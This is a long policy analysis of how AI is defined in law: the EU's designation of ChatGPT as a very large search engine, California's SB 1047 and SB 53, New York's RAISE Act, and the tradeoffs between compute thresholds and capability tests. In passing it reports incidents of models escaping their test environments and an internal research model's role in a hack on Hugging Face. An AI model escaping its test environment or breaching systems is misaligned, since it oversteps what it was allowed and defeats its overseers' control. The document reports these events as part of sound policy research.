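They propose a hybrid in which the Commission would designate ChatGPT as a search engine and OpenAI would also have to assess the risks from its platform-like parts. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam quoted in The Next Web, adds that ChatGPT also resembles a publisher of its own content. The Act has no category for that, because its drafters were thinking about how companies handle other people's content.

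### From proposal to designation

In a 2023 paper, written when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web, Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine of the consultancy AWO examined how the Commission could designate it. Their *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) describes the outcome. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024 and has published its European user numbers every six months since. The count had risen from 11.2 million to 41.3 million by March 2025, according to Search Engine Land, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure.

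| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | Below the threshold |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | The Commission starts its assessment |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | The Commission designates ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | Heavier duties apply by January 2027 |

When OpenAI disclosed 120.4 million monthly users on 22 October 2025, Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* still described designation as hypothetical. By February the Commission was leaning towards designation, and Stieffatre (2026) reported in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen hoped to finish the assessment in the first quarter of the year. The assessment was still under way in late April, according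 to Brandstätter (2026) in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, and the decision came five months after Virkkunen's target.

The Commission was faster than the three years between the scholars' proposal and the designation suggest. If only the search feature counted, the service was too small to designate until OpenAI published its figure in October 2025. The Commission designated it ten months later. Counting all of the chatbot's users might have led to an earlier designation, but that would have required a broader reading of the law, under which answers generated without a web search also count as search.

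OpenAI doesn't appear to have disputed that its search feature is a search engine. In April 2026 it said it had published the user numbers in line with its existing obligations, GDN Online reported. On its page about the Act, OpenAI describes the count as covering "our online search features" and says nobody should rely on the figure for other purposes. OpenAI is therefore treating search as a separate service inside ChatGPT and leaving ordinary conversation out of the count.

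Separating the two groups of users is difficult because ChatGPT often decides whether to search. For this reason, Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user. They cite an estimate that the chatbot searches the web for 46 per cent of prompts. If each prompt had that chance independently, a person who sent five in a month would have a 95 per cent chance of triggering at least one search. OpenAI's search count would then include most regular users, even though ChatGPT had answered more than half of prompts without searching. The count is good evidence that the service is large, but it is a poor measure of how much of the service is search.

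### What the designation covers

The European Commission explained in only two sentences why ChatGPT, as a "hybrid service", qualifies as a search engine. The Commission seems to use "hybrid" to mean a chatbot that also searches. Lorente and Gardhouse used it to mean a service that belongs partly to two legal categories, but the Commission chose one of them for ChatGPT.

By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses in areas including illegal content, elections, minors and users' mental well-being. It must also pay for independent audits, give vetted researchers access to data and publish a repository of advertisements. The repository matters because ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026, according to PPC Land. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches.

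The announcement named ChatGPT as a whole, but justified the decision only by ChatGPT's ability to search. The Commission had not published the full decision by 4 September, when The Next Web, drawing on Politico's reporting, gave an example of a use the Act might not cover. The Act should cover ChatGPT's answer when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but it may not cover the conversation if the same user then discusses whom to vote for.

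The difference matters most for risks that build up during long conversations. Suppose a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT for clinics that treat depression, and the chatbot searches the web and lists some. They then talk for three hours without another search, and the child comes back every night. On a narrow reading, OpenAI has to consider whether the list of clinics was accurate and safe, but not whether the child is becoming dependent on the chatbot. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, named emotional dependency and addictive design as risks that the designation might miss. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship.

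There is also a case for a broad reading. Article 34 requires a designated company to assess risks from the design of its service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one of these. In its announcement, the Commission also claims investigative powers over "any related system". Past practice supports the broad reading less. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not for its messaging, so a designation can name a whole service but be based on only one part of it.

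OpenAI could make ChatGPT search more or less often for purely technical reasons, and on a narrow reading each change would affect how much of the product the Act's strictest rules cover. The designation would stay in place, because the number of people who trigger at least one search a month would hardly change.

The EU's AI Act doesn't clearly fill the gap. Its duties for the most advanced models concern dangers such as biological weapons, autonomous hacking and loss of control. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Politico that the guidance focused more on "so-called existential risks" than on fundamental rights.

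### How Ofcom divided the same product

Ofcom faced the same question under the Online Safety Act and answered it more explicitly. In a footnote to its Category 2A entry for "ChatGPT Search", it applies OpenAI's extra duties to the design and operation of the search engine and to the "search content" it presents. It leaves undecided whether they cover the rest of the chatbot's output. In the example of the depressed teenager, the list of clinics is probably search content and the three-hour conversation probably isn't.

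Ofcom treated Facebook's Feed Deep Dive in the same way, although that assistant sits inside a social network. The European Commission's thinking differs. A Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT resembled a search engine because it can send users to websites, but that the conclusion would have been different for an assistant built into social media, "as Grok is". Grok, xAI's chatbot, is part of X, which is already in the EU's top tier as a platform, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok under that designation in January 2026.

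So an assistant's legal class can depend on where its owner puts it. In the EU, a chatbot inside a social network falls under the rules for platforms, while one with its own website qualifies as a search engine if it can search. Under British rules, either can contain a search engine. The British method makes companies' duties clearer but always leaves part of the chatbot outside the category. The Commission's vaguer announcement leaves it room to argue that the category covers more of the chatbot.

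### Other assistants and the Digital Markets Act

No other standalone chatbot appears in either regulator's class of large search engines. Google Search and Bing are on both lists, and both contain AI features, so their owners already have duties for some of what those features do. The law firm Burges Salmon warned in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026) that any assistant with live web search could be classified as ChatGPT was, because the Commission looks at what a service does rather than what its owner calls it. A chatbot without web search would not face this risk, however many people used it.

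Vermeulen and Lemoine also write that gatekeeper status for OpenAI under the Digital Markets Act "no longer looks far-fetched". The Act doesn't list generative AI among the services it regulates, but it does list search engines. The test is harder to meet, because the Act presumes a company is a gatekeeper only if it has met the user thresholds in each of the last three financial years. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT search first passed 45 million users during 2025, so the presumption couldn't apply before the end of 2027. The Commission could act sooner only after a market investigation.

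Being classified as a search engine under that law can also be an advantage. Search Engine Journal reported that in a July 2026 decision about Google, the Commission allowed chatbots with search functions to qualify for access to Google's search data if they meet the Act's definition of a search engine. A company could therefore want this classification under one law and resist it under another, which would make it awkward to argue in either case that its chatbot doesn't really search.

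### Britain's plan to cover the rest

*The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, explains that the Act applies to search services and to services on which users share content with each other. A chatbot that talks with each user privately is neither, unless it searches the web. Ofcom would have to ignore the Act's wording to interpret it as covering a private chatbot that doesn't search the web.

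The British government wants to change the law to make more chatbots protect people from illegal content, and it opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December 2026 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026) reports that the plan also covers media generators and coding tools. In June, *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that separate restrictions planned for under-16s were expected to cover chatbots too.

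The inclusion of coding tools suggests how such a definition could widen. Ministers would want to regulate one-to-one conversation because of concern about children and companionship, but a legal test for conversation with an AI model also covers a programmer asking for help with software. Ministers will have to decide whether to write exceptions, and companies that make professional tools have a reason to ask for them.

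### How far the category really stretched

The Commission brought ChatGPT into a 2022 category without amending it, so an old definition can cover a product that its drafters did not foresee. But ChatGPT had also come closer to fitting the definition. It could not search the web in 2022, and the Commission acted only after OpenAI had added that ability, promoted it and reported its user numbers. The case was partly reclassification, as was WhatsApp's after Meta added Channels. It is weaker evidence that regulators can extend a category to a product that has none of the category's usual features.

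The part of ChatGPT that least resembles older services still has no clear regulatory status. If people increasingly get information and advice through conversation instead of search, the search engine category could cover a smaller share of what they see, even as regulators designate more services.

The full text of the Commission's decision should show whether it considered the chat function. OpenAI's first risk assessment will show how the company reads its duties, although the public may not see it until after the first independent audit. Stronger evidence would come if the Commission opened a case about emotional dependency in conversations that involved no search, because it would then be adopting the broad reading. OpenAI could ask the EU's courts to decide whether Article 34 supports that reading.

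OpenAI has not publicly challenged the designation itself. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) points out that OpenAI would have to dispute a classification based largely on its own numbers. A company normally has two months and ten days from notification to bring such a case, so the deadline has probably passed. The first court ruling on whether a chatbot is a search engine may therefore come in a case brought by another company, or in a later dispute over a fine.

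## What lobbying and amendment have done to frontier AI definitions so far

The Commission brought ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act by interpreting a definition already in law. Frontier AI definitions have mostly changed earlier, while legislators were still negotiating the text or before officials could enforce it. These changes are best documented in California, where committee staff describe successive versions of a bill and quote letters from companies and campaigners.

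### The definition Newsom vetoed

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One draft let a developer decide that its own model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", but legislators later dropped the exemption. The bill they sent to Governor Gavin Newsom covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required the Government Operations Agency to keep the definition current. From 2027, the agency would have reset the compute threshold each year by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The 100-million-dollar cost threshold was set in the statute and would have risen with California's consumer prices. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold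 to cover more efficient training, but the law would still not have covered a model that cost less than the statutory amount to train.

The cost test would also have shifted without amendment as chip prices changed. If a chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours, which cost 111 million dollars at two dollars an hour. At 1.50 dollars an hour, the same run would cost 83 million dollars, and a developer could use about 1.2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. Cheaper chips let more models cross a fixed compute threshold, and the cost test would have excluded some of them.

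Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. CSIS describes significant industry pushback, but he gave other reasons in his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. The message does not show how much the pushback influenced him.

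He then appointed a working group of academics, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise on a new law. In April 2025 the Institute for Law & AI commented on the group's draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). It agreed that legislators would have to update any threshold and warned that numerical ones were especially likely to become obsolete. In its final report in June, the group recommended a way to change the metrics as well as the numbers. It also cautioned against generic tests of company size, because small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential models and a revenue test can catch a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

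### SB 53 between July and September 2025

Senator Scott Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became a frontier AI bill in July 2025, when his announcement *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* set out disclosure duties for the largest AI companies. The July text defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. From 2027, the Attorney General could redefine the term each year by regulation.

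The Attorney General could adjust the definition only for well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, he had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

Legislators added a revenue test to the bill in July. In its analysis for a hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a minimum annual revenue of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups. By 5 September the minimum had risen to $500 million, and the bill had two classes of developer instead of one.

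The second change makes the first harder to judge, because together they removed most obligations from some developers and added some for others. Among developers that have trained a model above the compute line, one with $50 million in annual revenue would have had no duties under the July amendments, while one with $300 million and one with $2 billion would have had all of them. Under the final law, the $2 billion developer still has all the duties. The other two must publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers.

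A less visible amendment removed many models from the law's scope. In the July text, the duties applied to every general-purpose model that a large developer released, although the developer could leave out models it considered harmless if it explained why. In the final law, they apply only to models that were themselves trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that distils its largest model into a small one would have had to account for both before, but can now leave out the small one.

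Legislators also took away the Attorney General's power over the definition. The Department of Technology is now to send legislators recommendations each year, the first by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, presents that review as an answer to "scope creep", in which growing training runs bring more developers under the law. The committee's staff had the opposite problem in mind, since better training methods may let developers build a dangerous model with less compute.

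The statute's wording supports Orrick's reading. As quoted by the California Department of Technology, it calls for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That excludes a model that lags behind the leaders but can still help to kill 50 people. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

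### A narrower incident and a real one

The same round of amendments changed what counts as a catastrophe. The threshold fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July text to more than 50 in the final law, which widens the definition. But the final law also narrowed it by requiring a single incident, where the July text had also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". A month of linked attacks that killed 120 people in ten cities would have met the July test but might not meet the present one.

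Legislators narrowed the definition of a reportable incident too. Under the July version, a developer had to report a loss of control that caused death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property". In the final law, the loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury.

The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 triggered no disclosure rule under California's law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Under the July 2025 draft of the law, OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack if it had caused Hugging Face a financial loss.

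### Who asked for the changes

The strongest evidence that lobbying mattered comes from the committee's staff, who wrote in their September analysis that the bill had "been narrowed in several significant ways" to "address opposition concerns". The changes they listed include the higher revenue threshold, the exclusion of smaller models, the Attorney General's power and the narrower range of incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

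Particular changes are harder to connect to particular companies. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. In their joint letter, they thanked Wiener for earlier improvements and asked for more, including a 60-day period to correct violations before any penalty.

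The associations first complained that the bill covered too few developers. They argued that it should "focus on model risk, not developer size", citing DeepSeek and the working group's advice against company-wide tests. Large technology companies belong to these associations, and a company already facing the duties has a reason to want its smaller rivals to face them too, much as TikTok wanted YouTube covered in Australia. The associations may also have been attacking the bill's basic design to weaken all of it. Either way, they failed, because the revenue test stayed at 500 million dollars. No one requested that figure in the letters the committee printed, so its origin remains unclear.

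Anthropic supported the bill, telling the committee that the duties would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and that all covered models would be "legally held to this standard". It argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. It also approved of exempting smaller companies, which it considered less likely to build powerful models. Anthropic was lobbying for a narrow category that included itself, which shows that companies do not always want to escape regulation or impose it on rivals.

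Campaigners also lobbied. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and unions and dozens of AI safety and consumer groups supported it. Some of these groups may not have updated their positions before staff analyzed the bill, because the amendments had appeared only the week before.

### New York adopts California's wording

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still changing, and set different thresholds. The original text defined a frontier model as one that had used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from a frontier model at a cost above $5 million. The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

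CSIS suggests that legislators added the clause on distilled models because of DeepSeek-R1, which had alarmed policymakers in January 2025. The clause would have covered a kind of model that now falls outside the definition. For example, training a small model on a larger one's outputs with 6 × 10^24 operations costs about 6.7 million dollars, at the chip speed assumed above and two dollars per chip-hour.

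Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. In March 2026 the legislature replaced its definitions with California's and dropped the clause on distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the change narrows the class of developers with the heaviest duties and may ease compliance for companies that operate in both states.

Replacing a spending test with a revenue test can move a company into or out of the large developer category. A laboratory that spent 400 million dollars on training and earned 100 million was a large developer under the first version but isn't under the second. A company that earned 600 million and spent 90 million training one model past the compute line was outside the first version but has the full duties under the second. The first kind of company is probably more common, since few businesses train at this scale for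 so little. Morrison Foerster's description therefore seems right for the top tier.

The amendments widened other parts of the law. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations now has basic reporting duties, whatever the model cost, and New York reduced its threshold for mass harm from 100 casualties to 50. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and help pay for a new supervisory office. But the legislature cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

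It is unclear why legislators deleted the distillation clause. CSIS thinks they probably realised that naming one technique would miss equally dangerous small models built in other ways, but that would be a reason to broaden the clause, and deleting it left all such models out. A simpler explanation is that legislators wanted to match California's SB 53, which had no such clause. CSIS reports "fierce opposition" to the original bill's requirement for mandatory outside evaluation, which legislators also removed, but no comparable evidence links a company to the change on distillation.

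### One wording in several states

Illinois then enacted the same definitions in SB 315. An earlier Illinois bill, H.B. 3506, appears to have been written to cover cheaper models too, based on what a developer had spent over the previous year. A Michigan bill still takes that approach, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million for all of a developer's models in a year. A Massachusetts bill uses California's thresholds.

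Copying another state's text saves legislators work and gives companies one test to apply. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws, but still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make.

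CSIS attributes much of the similarity in wording to the small number of people involved, so the similarity doesn't prove that one company's lobbying spread from state to state. The same companies, campaign groups and academics took part in several of the negotiations, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both California's expert report and the EU's code of practice. Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, is at OpenAI. Both had finished their work on the report before they moved.

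Amendment doesn't always take duties away. California legislators added mandatory independent audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them by September, but Illinois kept its audit requirement.

| Change | Removed | Added | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 amendments | Nothing from the definition | Revenue test of $100 million | Narrower |
| SB 53, September 2025 amendments | A covered developer's smaller models; the Attorney General's power to redefine the class | Revenue test of $500 million; light duties for every developer above the compute line | Narrower at the top, wider at the bottom |
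| RAISE Act, March 2026 amendments | Compute-cost tests; distilled models | California's revenue test and its lighter class | Mostly narrower at the top, wider at the bottom |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | No part of California's definition | Mandatory independent audits | Same companies, heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 draft | California's revenue test | Combined tests of revenue and AI spending; power to raise thresholds only | Different companies |
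| EU guidelines, 2025 | Nothing from the Act | A compute figure for general-purpose models; a one-third test for modified ones | Clearer, with the Act unchanged |

### A federal definition

The federal government has spent more effort on stopping state laws than on writing a definition. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws. None of these actions had changed the three state definitions.

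The FRONTIER Act came closer to replacing them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the named sponsor of the July 2026 text, which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on her website. The House bill counts spending on AI as well as revenue, but its heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests. A laboratory that sold nothing would therefore still escape those duties, however much it spent.

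Other parts of the draft are broader than California's law. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if it injured no one, so the Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit, and licensed outside organisations would also assess the very large ones. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide whether to raise them.

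The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it. A federal definition could affect California even if Congress left state law in place, because the state's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

### Europe's number and its guidelines

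During the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the broad models on which other products are built, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The European Parliament wanted binding duties. Two national developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had a stake in the outcome. The compromise imposed light duties on providers of all general-purpose models and reserved heavier ones for providers of models with systemic risk.

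According to CSIS, the EU's negotiators used the compute threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order as a benchmark and set their own at a tenth of that figure. They also let the Commission consider a model's size, training data, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that the numerical criteria miss. California's working group cited both provisions as a way to keep a definition flexible, but the state's legislators adopted neither.

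The EU AI Act gives no figure for the wider class of general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set one at 10^23 operations, above which a model's provider normally has the basic duties on documentation and copyright. California's trade associations had asked for a limit on responsibility for models that outsiders modify, similar to the one-third rule in those guidelines, but the state's final law has none. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary decide when a modification is substantial.

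The Commission can change its guidelines faster than it can change the 10^25 threshold. It can rewrite the guidelines by itself because they aren't binding, but changing the threshold under Article 51(3) requires a delegated act, which the Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The 2025 requests for a higher threshold had produced no change by April 2026, so lobbying for a narrower category had failed in the one jurisdiction where officials can act without a new statute.

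### Since the first law took effect

SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, and since then the pressure in California has been to make the rules stricter. In August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for a change to the law when it requested monitoring during training and testing. It defined the incidents to watch for narrowly, as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would add duties but would not bring more companies under the law, because anyone who has started to train a model above the compute threshold is already a frontier developer.

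On 18 November, Newsom went further and backed baseline standards for "all AI companies", independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement and outside audits. His office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, and those incidents are more likely to explain the reversal than any lobbying campaign.

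"All AI companies" could mean companies of every size, or only those the law already covers. Under the first reading, the revenue test that legislators spent the summer of 2025 adjusting would disappear. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

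### Which prediction the record fits

The amendments of 2025 and early 2026 mostly fit the prediction that politicians will narrow the text. They reduced the number of companies with the heaviest duties and dropped distilled and smaller models, and in California committee staff recorded that legislators were responding to opponents. But these amendments came before any official could enforce the definitions. Sponsors often begin with more than they expect to keep, so a bill that shrinks before a vote is weak evidence that a law in force will shrink. California's definition is the only one that has been in use for nearly a year, and the proposals to change it would add duties or companies.

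Lobbying and amendment have done little to weaken the prediction that the category will widen. Legislators on both coasts fought over revenue, cost and distillation, but every version from SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act kept the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, on which that prediction depends.

The evidence for avoidance is weaker. Legislators made it easier to avoid the category by dropping distilled models and a covered developer's smaller models from it, but no document shows that a company asked for these changes for that purpose.

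The most lasting change may be the loss of the power to update the definition. SB 1047 provided for updates by yearly regulation, but the final SB 53 provides only for advice to the legislature, which makes the definition harder to correct in either direction. The department's first report, due by 1 January 2027, will show whether officials think the threshold is too low or too high, and Becerra's first months in office will show whether the legislature acts on such advice.

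## How far the platform record applies to AI models, and which definitions would hold up

California's officials must recommend a definition after less than a year of experience with their own law. They can draw on the longer record of platform laws, but online services differ from AI models in ways that matter for all three predictions.

### Where platforms and models differ

Outsiders can estimate a platform's audience. When the European Commission distrusted the platforms' own user counts, it turned to two firms that measure web traffic. No comparable service exists for training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU's rules, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary approach all rely on figures that developers report themselves. A developer can therefore hide compute that would put it over a threshold more easily than a platform can hide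 its users.

Compute is easier to audit, however, once a regulator has the records. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen a partner's product, whereas a training run uses a known number of chips for a known time, and somebody pays for them. Tracking chip purchases, the method Caputo describes, works best for the leading developers, because a run of 10^25 operations needs only about 2,300 chips for 100 days at the useful chip speed assumed earlier.

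Platform duties apply to services in use, and a platform without users harms nobody, but a model can do damage before any customer has it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face hack, which attributes the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". A test based on users or release would miss such a model. Platforms can also drop out of a category, as Stripchat left the EU's top tier when its audience fell. A model's training compute never falls, so the group of models above a fixed compute threshold should grow more steadily than the group of platforms above a user threshold.

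Rivals also matter less under a compute threshold. TikTok could compare YouTube's Shorts with its own feed and complain to officials, but an AI developer can't see whether a competitor used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train a model. Such complaints would return under a capability test, because a developer, like any other customer, can run a rival's released model through the same questions.

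Platform regulation and frontier AI both involve few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Mr Justice Johnson thought Parliament could have let a regulator judge Britain's largest platforms individually, and the same reasoning applies to frontier developers. With so few companies to watch, a regulator should notice an odd corporate reorganisation, which counts against the prediction that developers would restructure to avoid regulation.

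Slow designation is a larger problem for AI models than for platforms. The Commission took ten months to designate ChatGPT after OpenAI published a user count above the threshold, and the heavier duties start four months after that. Sexton listed GPT-5.5 among the frontier models in May 2026, and by August OpenAI was preparing to release Astra. If designating a single model took as long, its developer would often have replaced it by then.

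Courts have shaped the platform categories partly because those laws affect what people may read and post. Reddit and Wikimedia both raised rights claims. Frontier laws mostly require risk frameworks and incident reports, so a developer has fewer grounds for such claims, although in America it could object that a compulsory report forces it to speak. If fewer cases reach court, officials and companies will privately settle more questions about counting, and a narrow reading could spread without outsiders noticing.

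### Whether the analogy misleads

The most serious objection to the comparison is that the thresholds measure different kinds of things. A platform's user count is part of the harm, because an illegal post on a larger service can reach more people. Training compute is only one cause of a model's ability, and it becomes a weaker guide as training methods improve. The meaning of a 10^26-operation threshold will therefore change by 2030, while a threshold of 45 million users will mean roughly what it does now. On this view, studying platforms will teach legislators to improve the counting rules, but compute will still fail as a measure.

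The useful part of the record concerns how institutions behave, and the behavior it shows does not depend on the technology. British ministers kept a definition they disliked because they lacked the research to write a better one and feared delay. The Commission put off updating its compute threshold. Companies chose their own counting methods wherever the law left them room.

American export controls on supercomputers are a closer precedent. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how, in the 1990s, the controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the threshold. Although the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly, the measure itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". The platform record is therefore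 a good guide to who will change a definition of frontier AI, but a poor guide to how quickly a compute threshold will become outdated.

### What belongs in the statute

Legislators can write a definition into a statute, leave it to an agency's regulations, or divide it between them. Statutes are harder to pass and to overturn than regulations. Agencies know more about the subject and can revise their rules more often, but American rulemaking takes from several months to several years. An agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers them and then waits at least 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. White House review of economically significant rules adds months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on selling AI chips to China.

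American courts also now defer less to agencies. Congress let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined them as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. A court upheld the definition in 2011 because the law was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that form of deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so a court today would decide for itself which reading fits the statute better. It would do the same if an agency revised the meaning of "frontier model" without explicit authority.

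An agency's explicit authority to change a definition can still be too narrow or too broad. If the agency may change only the compute figure, it cannot switch to another measure when compute stops being the right one. If it may choose any criterion, a court could apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical agency that, ten years after a law passes, adds a capability test to reach a new kind of system that needs little compute. A sceptical court might strike the test down.

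The safest approach is for the statute to state its purpose, name the measures officials may use, and expressly let them replace one with another. Regulations can then set the numbers and counting rules. In its 2025 comments, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) suggested that a purpose clause could limit future updates to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk. The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise the numbers but not change what they measure. These doctrines govern federal agencies, and state courts apply their own rules to state agencies.

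### Compute lines and capability tests

A fixed compute line leaves officials little discretion, and most developers can tell in advance which side they are on. But it is prone to passive drift in both directions and to reclassification. Ansari cites four ways to build a strong model below the line: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model that is already trained, and using a lot of compute for inference.

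Ball and Ramakrishnan add counting problems that will get harder:

- If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does running it count as training?
- If a model above the line discovers a better design, does the law also cover a cheaper model built on that design?

Two states with the same figure could answer differently.

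A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps the category from widening, but older models drop out of it as training runs grow. It also makes one developer's status depend on the size of a rival's run, which the rival may never publish. A regulator would have to announce the current figure and would often have to guess it.

A capability test guards against the form of passive drift that a compute line handles worst, because it still covers a model that performs well but took little compute to train. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes covering general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would cover a model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Both definitions are relative, so models drop out of the category as the best models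 improve. Maldonado would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, write a definition based on the abilities that create the risks. That kind of test could keep a dangerous model in the category after other models surpass it.

Nobody can measure most capabilities until a model has been trained, so a pure capability test can't govern the training itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability triggers the duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. The public depends heavily on developers' own testing, so a capability test is safer when outsiders run it.

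*Legal Considerations* also discusses a test based on what regulators understand. America's Toxic Substances Control Act treats any chemical missing from an official list as new and requires a licence to make it. A similar rule for AI would stop covering models as officials became familiar with them, which would keep the category from widening. Companies would then lobby officials to declare their models familiar.

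### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want most frontier duties to depend on the developer. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker. American regulators deal with drugs product by product because a drug does not change once it has left the factory. They supervise banks as whole institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

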